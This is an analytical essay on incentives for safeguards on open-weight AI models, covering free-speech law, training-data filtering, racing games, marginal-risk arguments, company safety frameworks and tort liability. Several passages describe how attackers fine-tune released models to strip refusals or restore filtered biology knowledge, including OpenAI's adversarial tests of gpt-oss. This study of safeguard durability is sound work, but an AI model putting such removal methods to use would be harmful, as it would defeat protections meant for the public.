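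One article in Lawfare argues that Bernstein's case does not help developers, because programmers read source code and use it to express ideas to each other, while weights are only instructions for a machine. Another Lawfare article disagrees, arguing that language models have a clear claim to be pure speech because of how developers make them and what they consist of, and that courts should allow restrictions only under the strictest test. The article still accepts that governments can regulate AI systems if they are careful about exactly what they regulate.

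The first view seems closer to how people use weights, since nobody reads them to learn what a developer thinks. But a court could accept that weights are speech and still uphold a restriction. In 2001 a federal appeals court treated a program for unlocking DVDs as speech, yet upheld an order against posting it online because the order targeted what the program did, not what it expressed. A rule against weights that give real help in making a biological weapon could rest on similar reasoning. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* calls the free-speech case against SB 1047 quite weak, though its contributors disagreed about whether the bill was good policy.

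A rule that requires developers to test a model but then lets them publish it freely would be much easier to defend than one that gives the government power to forbid publication. Restricting a model wouldn't necessarily be lawful just because it came from China. Foreign companies abroad have no First Amendment rights of their own, but Americans have a right to receive foreign material, which the Supreme Court recognised in 1965 in a case about communist propaganda sent by post.

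Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system anyway. When American courts allow officials to license speech at all, they usually require clear criteria, a quick decision and prompt review by a judge. A safety review could meet those conditions if its tests were specific and its deadlines short. The government would need any hold on publication to last until the judge ruled, because a ruling in its favour would have little effect once the weights were public.

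## What a developer gains and loses by adding safeguards

A developer that no government can compel to add safeguards may still add them if it gains more than it loses by doing so. Some of these gains and losses depend on what rival developers do, and those are the ones that can start a race downward or a ratchet upward.

| Cost or benefit | What it consists of | Does it depend on rivals? |
|---|---|---|
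| Research and computing | Building filters, running tests | Very little |
| Delay | Weeks or months before publication | Yes, a late release costs more if a rival publishes first |
| Lost capability | Gaps in knowledge, refusals of harmless requests | Partly, since gaps matter more if a rival's model lacks them |
| Users who leave | People who switch to a less restricted model | Yes, they need somewhere to go |
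| Avoided liability | Fewer or smaller claims after misuse | Partly, since a court may compare a developer with its industry |
| Access | Customers and markets that require safeguards | Little |
| Reputation | Credit for having safeguards, criticism for lacking them | Yes, people judge developers against each other |

Harm to strangers has no row of its own, because it affects a developer's profits only through liability, access or reputation.

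### The price of filtering

Filtering the training data is probably the most durable safeguard, so it matters what a developer loses by using it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) measured this loss by training several language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without text related to biological weapons. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens.

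The filter had two stages. A simple program first searched for words on a blocklist, such as "pathogen", and passed about 92% of the documents without further review. A small language model could then read the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. The strictest version skipped this second stage and removed every flagged document, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main training set.

The whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips, or about 2,880 chip-hours. At an illustrative price of $3 an hour, that costs less than $9,000. The second stage used 0.83% as much computing power as training did. This share should be smaller for a larger model, because the computing power needed for filtering depends on the amount of text, not on the size of the model trained on it.

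The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, but much worse on questions used as a proxy for knowledge that would help someone make a weapon. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The safeguard still held after 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as many as earlier safeguards had survived. It also held when the models were trained further on unrelated text. Circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its own processing of dangerous subjects, quickly failed that test. The filtered models' durability is useful commercially because customers often retrain open models for their own purposes and could do so without accidentally removing the safeguard.

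The attack took about 17 hours on two chips, so ten thousand steps is not a great obstacle in itself. O'Brien and colleagues think good training text would be harder to get. The relatively harmless collection they used, together with its test questions, cost more than $200,000 to make. Rosati and colleagues have doubts about how researchers measure the durability of filtering, which is another reason for caution. Adding circuit breaking made the filtered models worse at using dangerous information they were given, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information.

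For most developers, the bigger drawback of filtering is probably the risk of removing too much data. The reassuring test results cover subjects outside biology and come from small models that were not competitive even with others of their size. A company that sells to drug researchers has more to lose from a crude filter than one that sells to programmers. Filtering also comes before training, so a developer that discovers a serious gap afterwards may have to train the model again.

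### A game between two developers

Suppose two developers offer similar models and each earns 10. Each decides whether to add safeguards without knowing what the other will do. The numbers are invented:

- Safeguards cost 4, for research, delay and lost capability.
- They bring a private benefit, b, from avoided liability and from customers and markets that require them.
- A developer without safeguards takes 3 from a rival that has them, because some users switch.
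- That developer also pays a penalty, r, for looking worse than its rival. If neither has safeguards, neither pays it.

A developer's earnings depend on both choices:

| | Rival has safeguards | Rival has none |
|---|---|---|
| Developer has safeguards | 6 + b | 3 + b |
| Developer has none | 13 − r | 10 |

An outcome is stable if neither developer can gain by changing only its own choice. When neither has safeguards, if one developer alone adds them, its payoff goes from 10 to 3 + b, so this outcome is stable if b is at most 7. When both have safeguards, if one developer alone drops them, its payoff goes from 6 + b to 13 − r, so this outcome is stable if b is at least 7 − r.

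If r is zero, both thresholds are 7, and the market has only one stable outcome on each side of 7. When b is between 4 and 7, the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, like governments in a race to the bottom.

With a penalty of 5, however, both outcomes are stable for any b between 2 and 7, so the same market can race downward or ratchet upward. If b is 5, for example, each developer earns 11 when both have safeguards and 10 when neither does. In either case, if only one of them switches, it earns 8.

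What each expects of the other then decides the matter. If a developer thinks its rival will add safeguards with probability q, adding them pays when:

b + q × r ≥ 7

If b and r are both 5, a developer needs to think the chance is at least 40%. That minimum rises to 80% if b is only 3.

Temporary pressure can therefore have lasting effects. Suppose b is 5 and neither developer has safeguards. A large customer starts to insist on them, which raises b to 8, and both developers add them. If the customer later drops the requirement and b returns to 5, both keep their safeguards (an upward ratchet), because a developer that removed them alone would earn 8 instead of 11. But if b fell to 1 for a while, both would drop their safeguards, and neither would restore them when b returned to 5.

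Agreements between developers help only in part of this range. When b is above 4, both earn more with safeguards, so a credible promise from each could lead both to add them. When b is between 2 and 4, both having safeguards is stable, but they would earn more if neither had them, so they would agree to drop them if they could coordinate.

### What changes the benefit and the penalty

Any gain from safeguards that doesn't depend on what the developer's rival does belongs in b. Examples are lower expected payments for damages, a contract that requires testing, or continued access to a strict market where the developer earns money.

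The penalty r is zero if nobody can tell which model has better safeguards, however much people care about safety. Casper and colleagues found that developers often report little about their safeguards, which probably keeps r low. Independent testers could raise r by running the same tests on every open-weight model and publishing the results together. But a bad result does little harm to a developer whose users don't care about it.

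The threshold of 7 is the cost of safeguards, 4, plus the loss from users switching to a rival without them, 3. If better tools cut the cost to 2, both thresholds would fall by 2. With r at 5, it would then be stable for both developers to have safeguards, even if b were zero. If users switched more readily and the loss rose to 5, both thresholds would rise by 2.

A third developer makes the safer outcome harder to sustain. Suppose it never adds safeguards and takes a further 3 from each rival that does. Both outcomes are then stable for the other two when b is between 5 and 10, rather than between 2 and 7. When b is 4, two developers that would have kept their safeguards now drop them. Even if b is high enough for them to keep their safeguards, the third developer still sets the safety floor.

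### Published models of racing

Economists and computer scientists have built more detailed models of these choices. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman showed in 2016 how the value of being first can weaken developers' incentives to be safe. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much competition speeds up development.

Gan's model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses the best human experts in every field. Three laboratories each choose how much of their computing power to use for making models more capable. A laboratory that reaches the end of this period sooner is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys what all three have at stake. The model fixes the share of computing power devoted to safety at 5%.

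A laboratory accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the danger enough. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, where 0.01 means roughly a 1% chance of catastrophe if the total is small. Under a common rule that sets one pace for all three laboratories, a month's delay is worthwhile if it removes 0.0025, which makes up for the later profits. A racing laboratory requires about 0.083, or 33 times as much. The requirement rises by 0.005 because the laboratory counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, and by another 0.075 because it fears losing the prize.

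| | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three laboratories race | 18 months | 75% |
| One slows to the pace of the common rule | Differs between laboratories | 57% |
| A common rule binds all three | 69 months | 6% |

When one laboratory slows down, its rivals cut the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50% to 35%. This reduces risk by only 27% as much as the common rule does. Raising every laboratory's safety share from 5% to 25% helps more, but the laboratories respond by racing faster, and the risk falls only to about 54%.

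These figures are illustrative, not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of the contest to make the laboratories race at that speed. The model therefore can't show that real laboratories race this hard. Its result about restraint by a single laboratory is more useful, though it concerns speed rather than safeguards such as filtering.

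Gan also finds that complete openness would end the race. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, each laboratory's research would advance all of them together, and none could get ahead. Real releases fall short of this, according to Gan, because they come late, laboratories keep some research private, and foreign rivals benefit too. Open-weight releases fall further short because they usually come without the training data. The model also defines catastrophe as a failure or loss of control of AI, not deliberate misuse by someone who downloads the weights, so the result does not show that publishing weights is safe.

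### When weak rules backfire

A government that wants to raise b has to choose whom to regulate. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) consider a company that creates a general-purpose model and another that adapts it for a particular use. The creator sets the model's initial level of safety, the adapter can raise it, and the two companies share the revenue. In the simplest version, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds.

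If they split the revenue equally, each adds 0.25 and the final level is 0.5. Now suppose the government requires the adapter, but not the creator, to reach at least 0.49. The creator can do nothing and leave all the work to the adapter, which still makes a tiny profit by complying:

| Rule | Safety added by creator | Final safety | Creator's profit | Adapter's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
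| Adapter must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Creator must reach 0.5 and adapter 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The loss of safety is small in this example, but when revenue is split equally, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety. A minimum just above 0.375 would cut it by almost a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that for every way of sharing the revenue, unless one side takes all of it, some weak minimum reduces safety.

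Regulating both companies can leave both better off, as the last row shows. Each would gain if the other added more safeguards, but neither can trust the other to add them without a rule. This could explain why companies sometimes ask for regulation.

The model only partly fits open weights. It assumes that safer products earn more and that an adapter never reduces safety, but anyone who downloads an AI model's weights can try to remove its safeguards. A developer that gives its weights away may also receive none of the adapters' revenue. In the model, a creator with a very small share invests almost nothing in safety even without regulation, so a rule for adapters can hardly reduce that investment. The warning is more relevant to developers that earn money from their business users. If the law requires only those users to make an AI model safe, the developer may leave the work to them, even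 though only the developer could have filtered the training data.

### What a legal definition of openness rewards

The EU and some other governments impose lighter duties on models that count as open source, so how they define the term also affects what developers release. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) rates openness from 0, for a model nobody outside the developer can use, to 1, for a model with every component public and no restrictions on use. In the paper, a regulator sets an openness threshold, and a developer whose model falls below it bears an extra cost, called a penalty.

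A developer can open its model just enough to qualify, keep it closed and pay, or withdraw it. With the division of revenue held fixed, it will open the model if the penalty is at least:

threshold × [base performance + final performance × (revenue share − reputational gain − hosting cost)]

The revenue share is what the developer would receive from a closed model, the reputational gain is what it earns from being open, and the hosting cost is what it saves when users run the model themselves. Suppose base and final performance are both 1, the revenue share is 0.5, the reputational gain is 0.1 and the hosting cost is 0.05. A threshold of 0.4 then requires a penalty of 0.54, and a threshold of 0.8 requires 1.08. If performance doubles, so do the required penalties.

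It takes a larger penalty to get a developer to open a stronger model, because the developer has more revenue to give up. If the model is weak, a well-chosen rule can benefit both the developer and the companies that adapt the model. If it is strong, the rule can at best move income from the developer to those companies. A rule that defines openness strictly but sets a low penalty only makes the developer pay to keep a strong model closed.

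Qiu and colleagues leave misuse risks out of their model and assume that more openness is generally good. They count safety work only as an expense of opening an AI model. Their results can help predict whether a developer will publish, but not whether it will add safeguards first. An exemption that depends only on openness rewards filtered and unfiltered releases equally, so it does not raise b or r. It could even lower b if the duties it removes include safety testing.

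### An experiment on falling behind

All of these models assume that companies calculate their interests correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) instead observed how people played a simulated AI race for money in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Between June 2024 and July 2025, they recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and 340 finished. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test of the rules. The main analysis covers 338 people, whose average age was 28.5; 44% were South African and 11% were Polish.

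Each participant played the part of a company racing against one other participant. In every round both chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half. They also earned units of experimental money:

| Own choice | Rival chose Safe | Rival chose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth round on it had a 20% chance of ending after each round, for an average of nine. Whoever had taken more steps won 100 units, and players who tied got 50 each. The winner, or both players in a tie, then faced a risk of a setback that wiped out all their earnings from the race. This risk was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who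 had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing those earnings. A hundred units were worth £2, and participants received £2 for taking part plus a bonus of up to £5.

A small lead was very valuable under these rules. In a nine-round race, two players who always chose Safe would tie and earn 59 units each. If one of them instead chose Unsafe once, that player would win outright and expect about 99 units, even with the maximum risk at 90%.

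People chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, averaging 56.4% and 55.8% from the second round on. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted before the experiment that people would choose it less often at 90%. People's willingness to take risks, which the researchers measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, didn't predict their behaviour either. The group with a maximum risk of 10% chose Unsafe more often, at 64.0%. But the researchers added that group later, and 67 of its 97 members were South African, compared with 24 of 105 in the 60% group. The difference was not statistically significant after adjusting for nationality and other characteristics.

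The researchers arrived at the finding in the title by exploring the data after these predictions had failed. Participants who were behind chose Unsafe more often than those who were ahead. In the fullest analysis, after a round where both players had chosen Safe, each step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 34%, which would turn a 50% chance into 57%. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the researchers left out each player's first choice. After a player's own Unsafe choice, the pattern slightly reversed.

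The rival's last move was a stronger predictor. When a player had just chosen Safe and was roughly level with the rival, an Unsafe move by the rival raised the odds that the player would choose Unsafe next by about 83%, enough to turn a 50% chance into 65%. Even this result was weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance in the type of analysis the researchers had planned in advance. People who began with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later.

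### From players to companies

In the two-developer game, we would expect players to copy a rival's last move when both outcomes are stable, because an unsafe move makes a player less confident that the rival will be safe next time. But the experiment does not show that competition made people act less safely, because every participant had a rival and a prize to win, and there was no comparison group without competition. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge this and also warn that their analysis can't show that one player's move caused the other's.

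In a laboratory game, researchers can change one rule, keep the others fixed and see whether people behave differently, which nobody can do with real AI companies. In a follow-up, they could give some players a prize that does not depend on beating anyone, or let players make binding promises.

A company differs from these players in ways that could change the result in either direction. It has lawyers, investors and staff who may object to a dangerous release, and it risks far more than a £5 bonus. A misused model mostly hurts other people, whereas the players could hurt only themselves. The experiment had no customers who wanted safety and no public criticism, so it left out most of b and all of r. Because Unsafe development was always faster, players also couldn't find a safeguard that takes few resources, like the filter that O'Brien and colleagues built.

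The way researchers present such a game can also affect players' choices, at least when the players are AI models. Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same race. The models could often recall the rules but were worse at keeping track of the score and calculating expected earnings. Their choices sometimes changed when the researchers gave them the correct arithmetic or relabeled the answers, even though the rules stayed the same. In races with three to five players, adding competitors had no consistent effect on how often the models chose Unsafe.

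## Judging a release against models already available

A developer deciding whether a safeguard is worth adding may also consider whether it would protect anyone. If a rival has already published an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, people who want to do harm can use that one. The developer is then assessing the release's marginal risk, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines relative to existing alternatives such as closed models and other technologies. OpenAI cited low marginal risk when it published gpt-oss, and several companies have written similar comparisons into their safety policies.

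### The argument and when it holds

In full, the argument runs like this:

1. What a malicious person can do with AI depends on the most helpful model that person can get.
2. An equally capable model, with safeguards no stronger than the new one's, is already public.
3. Anyone who would misuse the new model could find and use the older one about as easily.
4. Publishing the new model therefore adds very little risk of misuse, and stronger safeguards on it would prevent very little.

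The conclusion follows if the premises are true. The second premise is most likely to be true when the older model has open weights. A closed model is a worse baseline because its provider can still withdraw it, as *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out.

People who make the argument often leave out the third premise. Suppose 100 people want to misuse a model of a certain capability, and 90 of them know of an unprotected model that capable and can run it. A second developer that puts perfect safeguards on an equally capable model stops at most the other 10. If that developer had released its model first, it would have stopped all 100, but only until a rival released an unprotected model.

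People who intend to misuse a model therefore tend to choose the least protected models available, so one careful developer may prevent little harm alone. For example, according to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Releasing another well-protected image generator does little to reduce that abuse while the modified models are available.

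The group of 10 could be larger than it looks. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, note that some malicious people may not know the riskiest model exists and may try a famous one instead. Others would find the riskiest model hard to run. A model with the same test scores as DeepSeek-V3 would still add risk if it ran on a laptop. Two models with different strengths may also be more useful together than either alone.

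The argument covers only deliberate misuse. Accidents, such as harmful medical advice, become more common as more people use poorly safeguarded models. If a popular developer drops its safeguards, it will probably cause more accidents, even if it gives terrorists no new help.

### How the baseline moves

A release that adds no risk leaves the baseline unchanged. But developers also accept releases that add a little, and each of these becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose the yearly chance of a serious attack is 1%, and every developer may publish a model that raises the current chance by up to a tenth. If each release adds the full tenth, the first raises the chance to 1.1%, which looks harmless. After ten releases it is 2.6%, and after twenty it is 6.7%, although every developer kept to the rule.

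The *International AI Safety Report* calls this a "boiling frog" scenario. The online discussion *Marginal risk is BS* describes two things that make it worse. First, a developer can get past the test by taking smaller steps. In its example, a single release that raised the risk by 21% would break the rule, but two that raised it by 10% each would not. Second, small increases from many developers add up. Ten companies that each add 1% in a month together add about 10%.

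### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers retrained the model to estimate how dangerous someone else could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests. The researchers imitated an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing power, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. Developers of earlier open models had usually reported how often the model refused harmful requests, which reveals little about what it can do once someone removes the refusals.

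They first trained away the refusals, which fell to nearly zero without much loss of general ability. They then trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology, with a web browser to help it, and separately in hacking. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out the two questions behind the work:

- Could an attacker bring the model up to what OpenAI calls High capability? In biology, this means giving novices meaningful help to create a known threat.
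- Would the release significantly advance what open models can do in biology?

OpenAI answered no to both questions. In biology, the retrained model beat o3, a closed OpenAI model below the High level, by one point on one internal test and did worse on the others. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing. In hacking, it scored below o3, and no model completed the simulated network attacks without hints. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model had not reached High, and Wallace and colleagues write that their results contributed to the decision to publish.

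The comparison with other open models probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what was already available, because the researchers did not retrain those models. But some scores were uncertain by several percentage points, so the tests could not reliably distinguish a small addition from none. The tests also did not measure how easy gpt-oss is to run and adapt.

OpenAI filtered gpt-oss's training data by roughly halving several biology datasets, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which OpenAI had trained without that cut. The filters that O'Brien and colleagues tested removed the biology documents they targeted instead of just reducing their number, and had a much larger effect, though on far smaller models.

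In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that OpenAI's decision rested on "a moving target". This is true of the second question, which compared gpt-oss with models already available, but not of the first, which used a fixed threshold. Because gpt-oss stayed below that threshold, OpenAI did not have to rely on the comparison alone. The decision would be harder if a model reached High when a similar one was already public. Wallace and colleagues think even small open models may reach High if progress continues. They advise developers to consider absolute risk as well, since a series of releases could raise capabilities to a dangerous level without any obvious jump.

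### Policies that let a company match its rivals

Some companies have already written down what they might do in that harder case. By October 2025, 13 organisations had published safety frameworks, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them compared risk with competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly. Four of the six were:

| Company and version | How rivals' models enter the decision |
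|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | It may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a highly capable model without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | It may adjust the security around its weights if similar public models have weaker security |
| Meta, February 2025 | A model is critical only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | It considers what a model adds to available tools, including open-weight models |

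Meta's test looks the most lenient toward open-weight models. Once one company publishes a model that makes an attack possible, no later model of equal ability is essential to that attack. Read literally, the test would let every developer after the first avoid the critical threshold, though Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies it.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is stricter. To lower its own safeguards, OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done. It must then judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and "keep our safeguards at a level more protective than the other AI developer".

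The last condition stops two companies with the same clause from undercutting each other, but both could still lower their safeguards to just above those of a third company. Suppose each has safeguards rated 8 out of 10, and the third company releases an equally capable model rated 2. If the first two judged the other conditions met, both could go down to 3. The lowest rating among the three would still be 2, but users would lose much of their protection against accidents and casual misuse.

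OpenAI also said in that version that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, the framework's highest level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced in September that Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity and needed stronger safeguards, so the matching clause may have changed since.

Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can check the facts such clauses depend on. A company may overestimate a rival's model or overlook its less visible safeguards, and competitive pressure makes both errors more tempting. Open weights make the check easier, because anyone can download the rival's model and test it. Testing still takes substantial resources, and even OpenAI lacked the capacity to retrain every model in its gpt-oss comparison.

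### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic does not publish its models' weights, but its policy shows how a rival's release can affect a company's promises. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level of capability. From October 2024, the policy allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, reasoning that Anthropic's own addition to the risk would be small.

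Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy on February 24, 2026 and dropped the pledge to pause, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The version in force since July 8, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says of the recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if careful developers paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

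Anthropic accepts that this situation had not yet arisen. The company therefore withdrew a commitment partly because it expected that others might not act with similar care, which comes close to a downward race in written promises. This does not show that Anthropic weakened any safeguard in practice, and the policy promises to maintain or improve its existing protections against known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic writes in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that the company had always warned it might revise key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones.

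Under the new policy, Anthropic also promises that if a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could add at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to equal or exceed it. A competitor that believes this promise has less reason to fear losing users by moving first. That fear was one of the obstacles in the two-developer game.

Anthropic makes a stronger promise about models powerful enough to automate AI research. If all competitors with such models can argue convincingly that they have contained catastrophic risk, Anthropic will delay its own until it does at least as well. The promise would no longer bind Anthropic if even one developer published such a model without safeguards, although the policy says the company would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

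### Fixed baselines, caps and their costs

Comparing a new product with existing ones does not have to lower standards. Williams and colleagues cite a principle from European transport regulation that a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art, so a train maker could not justify weak brakes by pointing to the worst train in service. If regulators or customers compared each open-weight release with the best-protected model of similar capability, each improvement in protection would become the minimum for the next release.

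Careful developers can help set that minimum. The *International AI Safety Report* observes that the frameworks of companies releasing open-weight models often become industry standards, and gives Meta's Llama models as an example. OpenAI published its gpt-oss method partly as guidance for others. But such tests were still rare in the 2025 reports that Casper and colleagues surveyed.

Another way to stop the drift is to fix the date of the baseline. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI considers whether a model gives novices meaningful help with biological or chemical threats compared with the tools available in 2021, though another of its documents allows for rivals' current conduct. For novel weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers'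 policies do not consistently specify which kind of baseline they use.

A cap on cumulative risk would work similarly. In the earlier example, a cap of 1.5% would allow four releases that each raised the risk by a tenth, bringing it to about 1.46%, and would block a fifth. But somebody would have to track the total risk across all developers, which no single company can do. Careless developers could also use up the allowance before a careful one was ready to publish.

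Defenders of the marginal comparison can reasonably reply to both proposals that almost any capable new model looks dangerous against a 2021 baseline, even one that adds nothing to what people can already download. Blocking that model would deprive researchers and businesses of it while criminals went on using the alternatives. Tse and colleagues consider the added risk minimal when an open model repeats capabilities that are cheap and accessible elsewhere. They would reserve the most intensive testing for releases that exceed the best closed models. But they say that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with such baselines, and that a comparison on the day of release doesn't show how much harm later modifications could cause.

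The reply is strongest against long delays and refusals to publish, which deprive users of a great deal, and much weaker against a safeguard that requires few resources. A developer that skips a filter like the one O'Brien and colleagues built, because its rival skipped one, may gain very little unless the filter would also have removed knowledge its customers need. Later developers can then cite its unfiltered model as one more that is already available.

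## Liability for harm done with a released model

Suppose a developer publishes a model, a stranger strips out its refusals, and a criminal uses the result to shut down a hospital's computers, causing a patient's death. The criminal has vanished or has no money, so the family sues the developer. If such families usually won, developers would have a financial reason to add safeguards even when their rivals did not. To win, the family has to show that the developer owed the patient a duty of care, that it was careless, and that its carelessness caused the death, and the family then has to collect the damages.

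### Negligence and a stranger's crime

Ramakrishnan concludes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under current American law. (A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can claim compensation.) Anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical injury normally has a duty to take reasonable care. The duty is much narrower for purely financial losses, so a company that only lost money in the attack might have no claim.

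Courts sometimes decide that a business has no duty to prevent other people's misconduct. Car dealers, for example, need not check that their customers have driving licences. But in 2008 Florida's Supreme Court held that a laboratory storing anthrax did have a duty to guard against its theft and criminal use. A model that gives real help with a biological weapon looks more like the anthrax case, while one that sends emails efficiently looks more like the car case. The AI researcher Andrew Ng has argued that liability should apply only to specific applications, never to the underlying models, but Ramakrishnan rejects this view.

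A developer may be liable even when someone else uses its model to commit a crime. Under a widely cited statement of American law, a crime does not excuse careless conduct if the likelihood of that crime is what made the conduct careless. A developer whose own tests showed that a modified model could carry out serious cyberattacks would struggle to argue that such an attack was unforeseeable. The case against the developer is much weaker if the model only taught a beginner to program and the beginner later became a hacker.

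American courts often decide whether a developer was careless by comparing the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. They don't simply defer to industry custom. In 1932 a federal appeals court held a tugboat company liable for lacking working radios, although carrying them was not yet customary. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) applies the same reasoning to AI, arguing that voluntary standards can carry legal weight because courts look for reasonable practice, not merely common practice. This could ratchet standards upward, because once one developer shows that a filter is cheap and effective, its rivals will find it harder to defend going without one.

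### Which model did the criminal use?

Causation is probably the hardest part to prove. The developer has no records of how private copies are used, so victims will find it harder to trace an attack to published weights than to a closed model. Ramakrishnan points out that this rewards developers for choosing the riskier way to release a model. Negligence law partly offsets this, since a court may decide that publishing the weights was itself careless.

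Even if investigators identify the model, the family may have to show that the missing safeguard would have prevented the attack. The developer can reply that the criminal would have used another unprotected model. This is the marginal-risk argument used as a legal defence, and it is unclear whether courts would accept it. If they did, an early careless release would help protect later developers who were also careless.

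Courts sometimes relax these rules when applying them would leave a whole class of victims without compensation. In 1980 California's Supreme Court let women harmed by DES, a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy, seek damages from its manufacturers in proportion to their market shares, because nobody could tell which company had made which pills. That solution would fit AI models badly because models differ in their safeguards, whereas the manufacturers had all sold the same drug. A careful developer would have to pay for harm done with a careless one's model.

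A foreign developer may also be hard to sue or collect from. In 2011 the US Supreme Court ruled that New Jersey's courts could not hear an injured worker's claim against an English machine maker that had not directed its business at the state. A Chinese laboratory that only posts weights on a global website could similarly argue that it had not directed its business at the state where it was sued. If the laboratory lost anyway, the family would have to find its assets in the United States or persuade a Chinese court to enforce the judgment. Alibaba would be easier to collect from because it has a cloud business abroad.

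### Product liability and free downloads

Product liability would relieve the family of some of this burden, because in certain cases a manufacturer must pay for harm from a defective product even if it took care. But American courts have not settled whether software is a product. Ramakrishnan thinks that even if it is, product liability would almost certainly not cover weights published without a commercial motive, because it applies only to commercial sale or distribution. It might apply to a company that gives weights away to sell more of something else, such as cloud services.

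Developers who escape product liability are still subject to negligence law. In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, Choi (2026) traces the assumption that open-source developers are immune from liability back to an old, discredited doctrine that protected charities from lawsuits. Giving a model away does not remove the duty to take care. A licence that disclaims all liability also offers little protection, since people harmed by the model, such as a hospital's patients, never agreed to it.

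Some lawyers would go further and make developers pay for harm even if they were not careless. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* would apply strict liability, which already covers abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. Ramakrishnan objects that developers would pay for all the harm their models do while receiving only part of the benefit, so they would remove useful abilities as well as dangerous ones. American courts have generally applied this rule to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them.

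### What a developer expects to pay

A developer's expected liability can be far smaller than the harm expected from its model. Suppose a model creates a 1% chance each year of an attack that does $1 billion of damage, so the expected harm is $10 million a year. If victims can trace 10% of such attacks to the model, and in those cases collect 20% of their damages, perhaps because the developer has only $200 million, then the developer expects to pay $200,000 a year, or 2% of the harm.

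Suppose a safeguard costing $2 million a year would halve the risk. It would prevent $5 million of expected harm, so it is worth having, and a court would probably call its absence careless. But it would save the developer only $100,000 in liability. Liability alone would lead the developer to add the safeguard only if it expected to pay for at least 40% of the harm.

| Change in the law | Attacks traced | Damages collected | Developer's expected bill | Saved by the safeguard |
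|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 20% | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Easier proof | 60% | 20% | $1.2 million | $600,000 |
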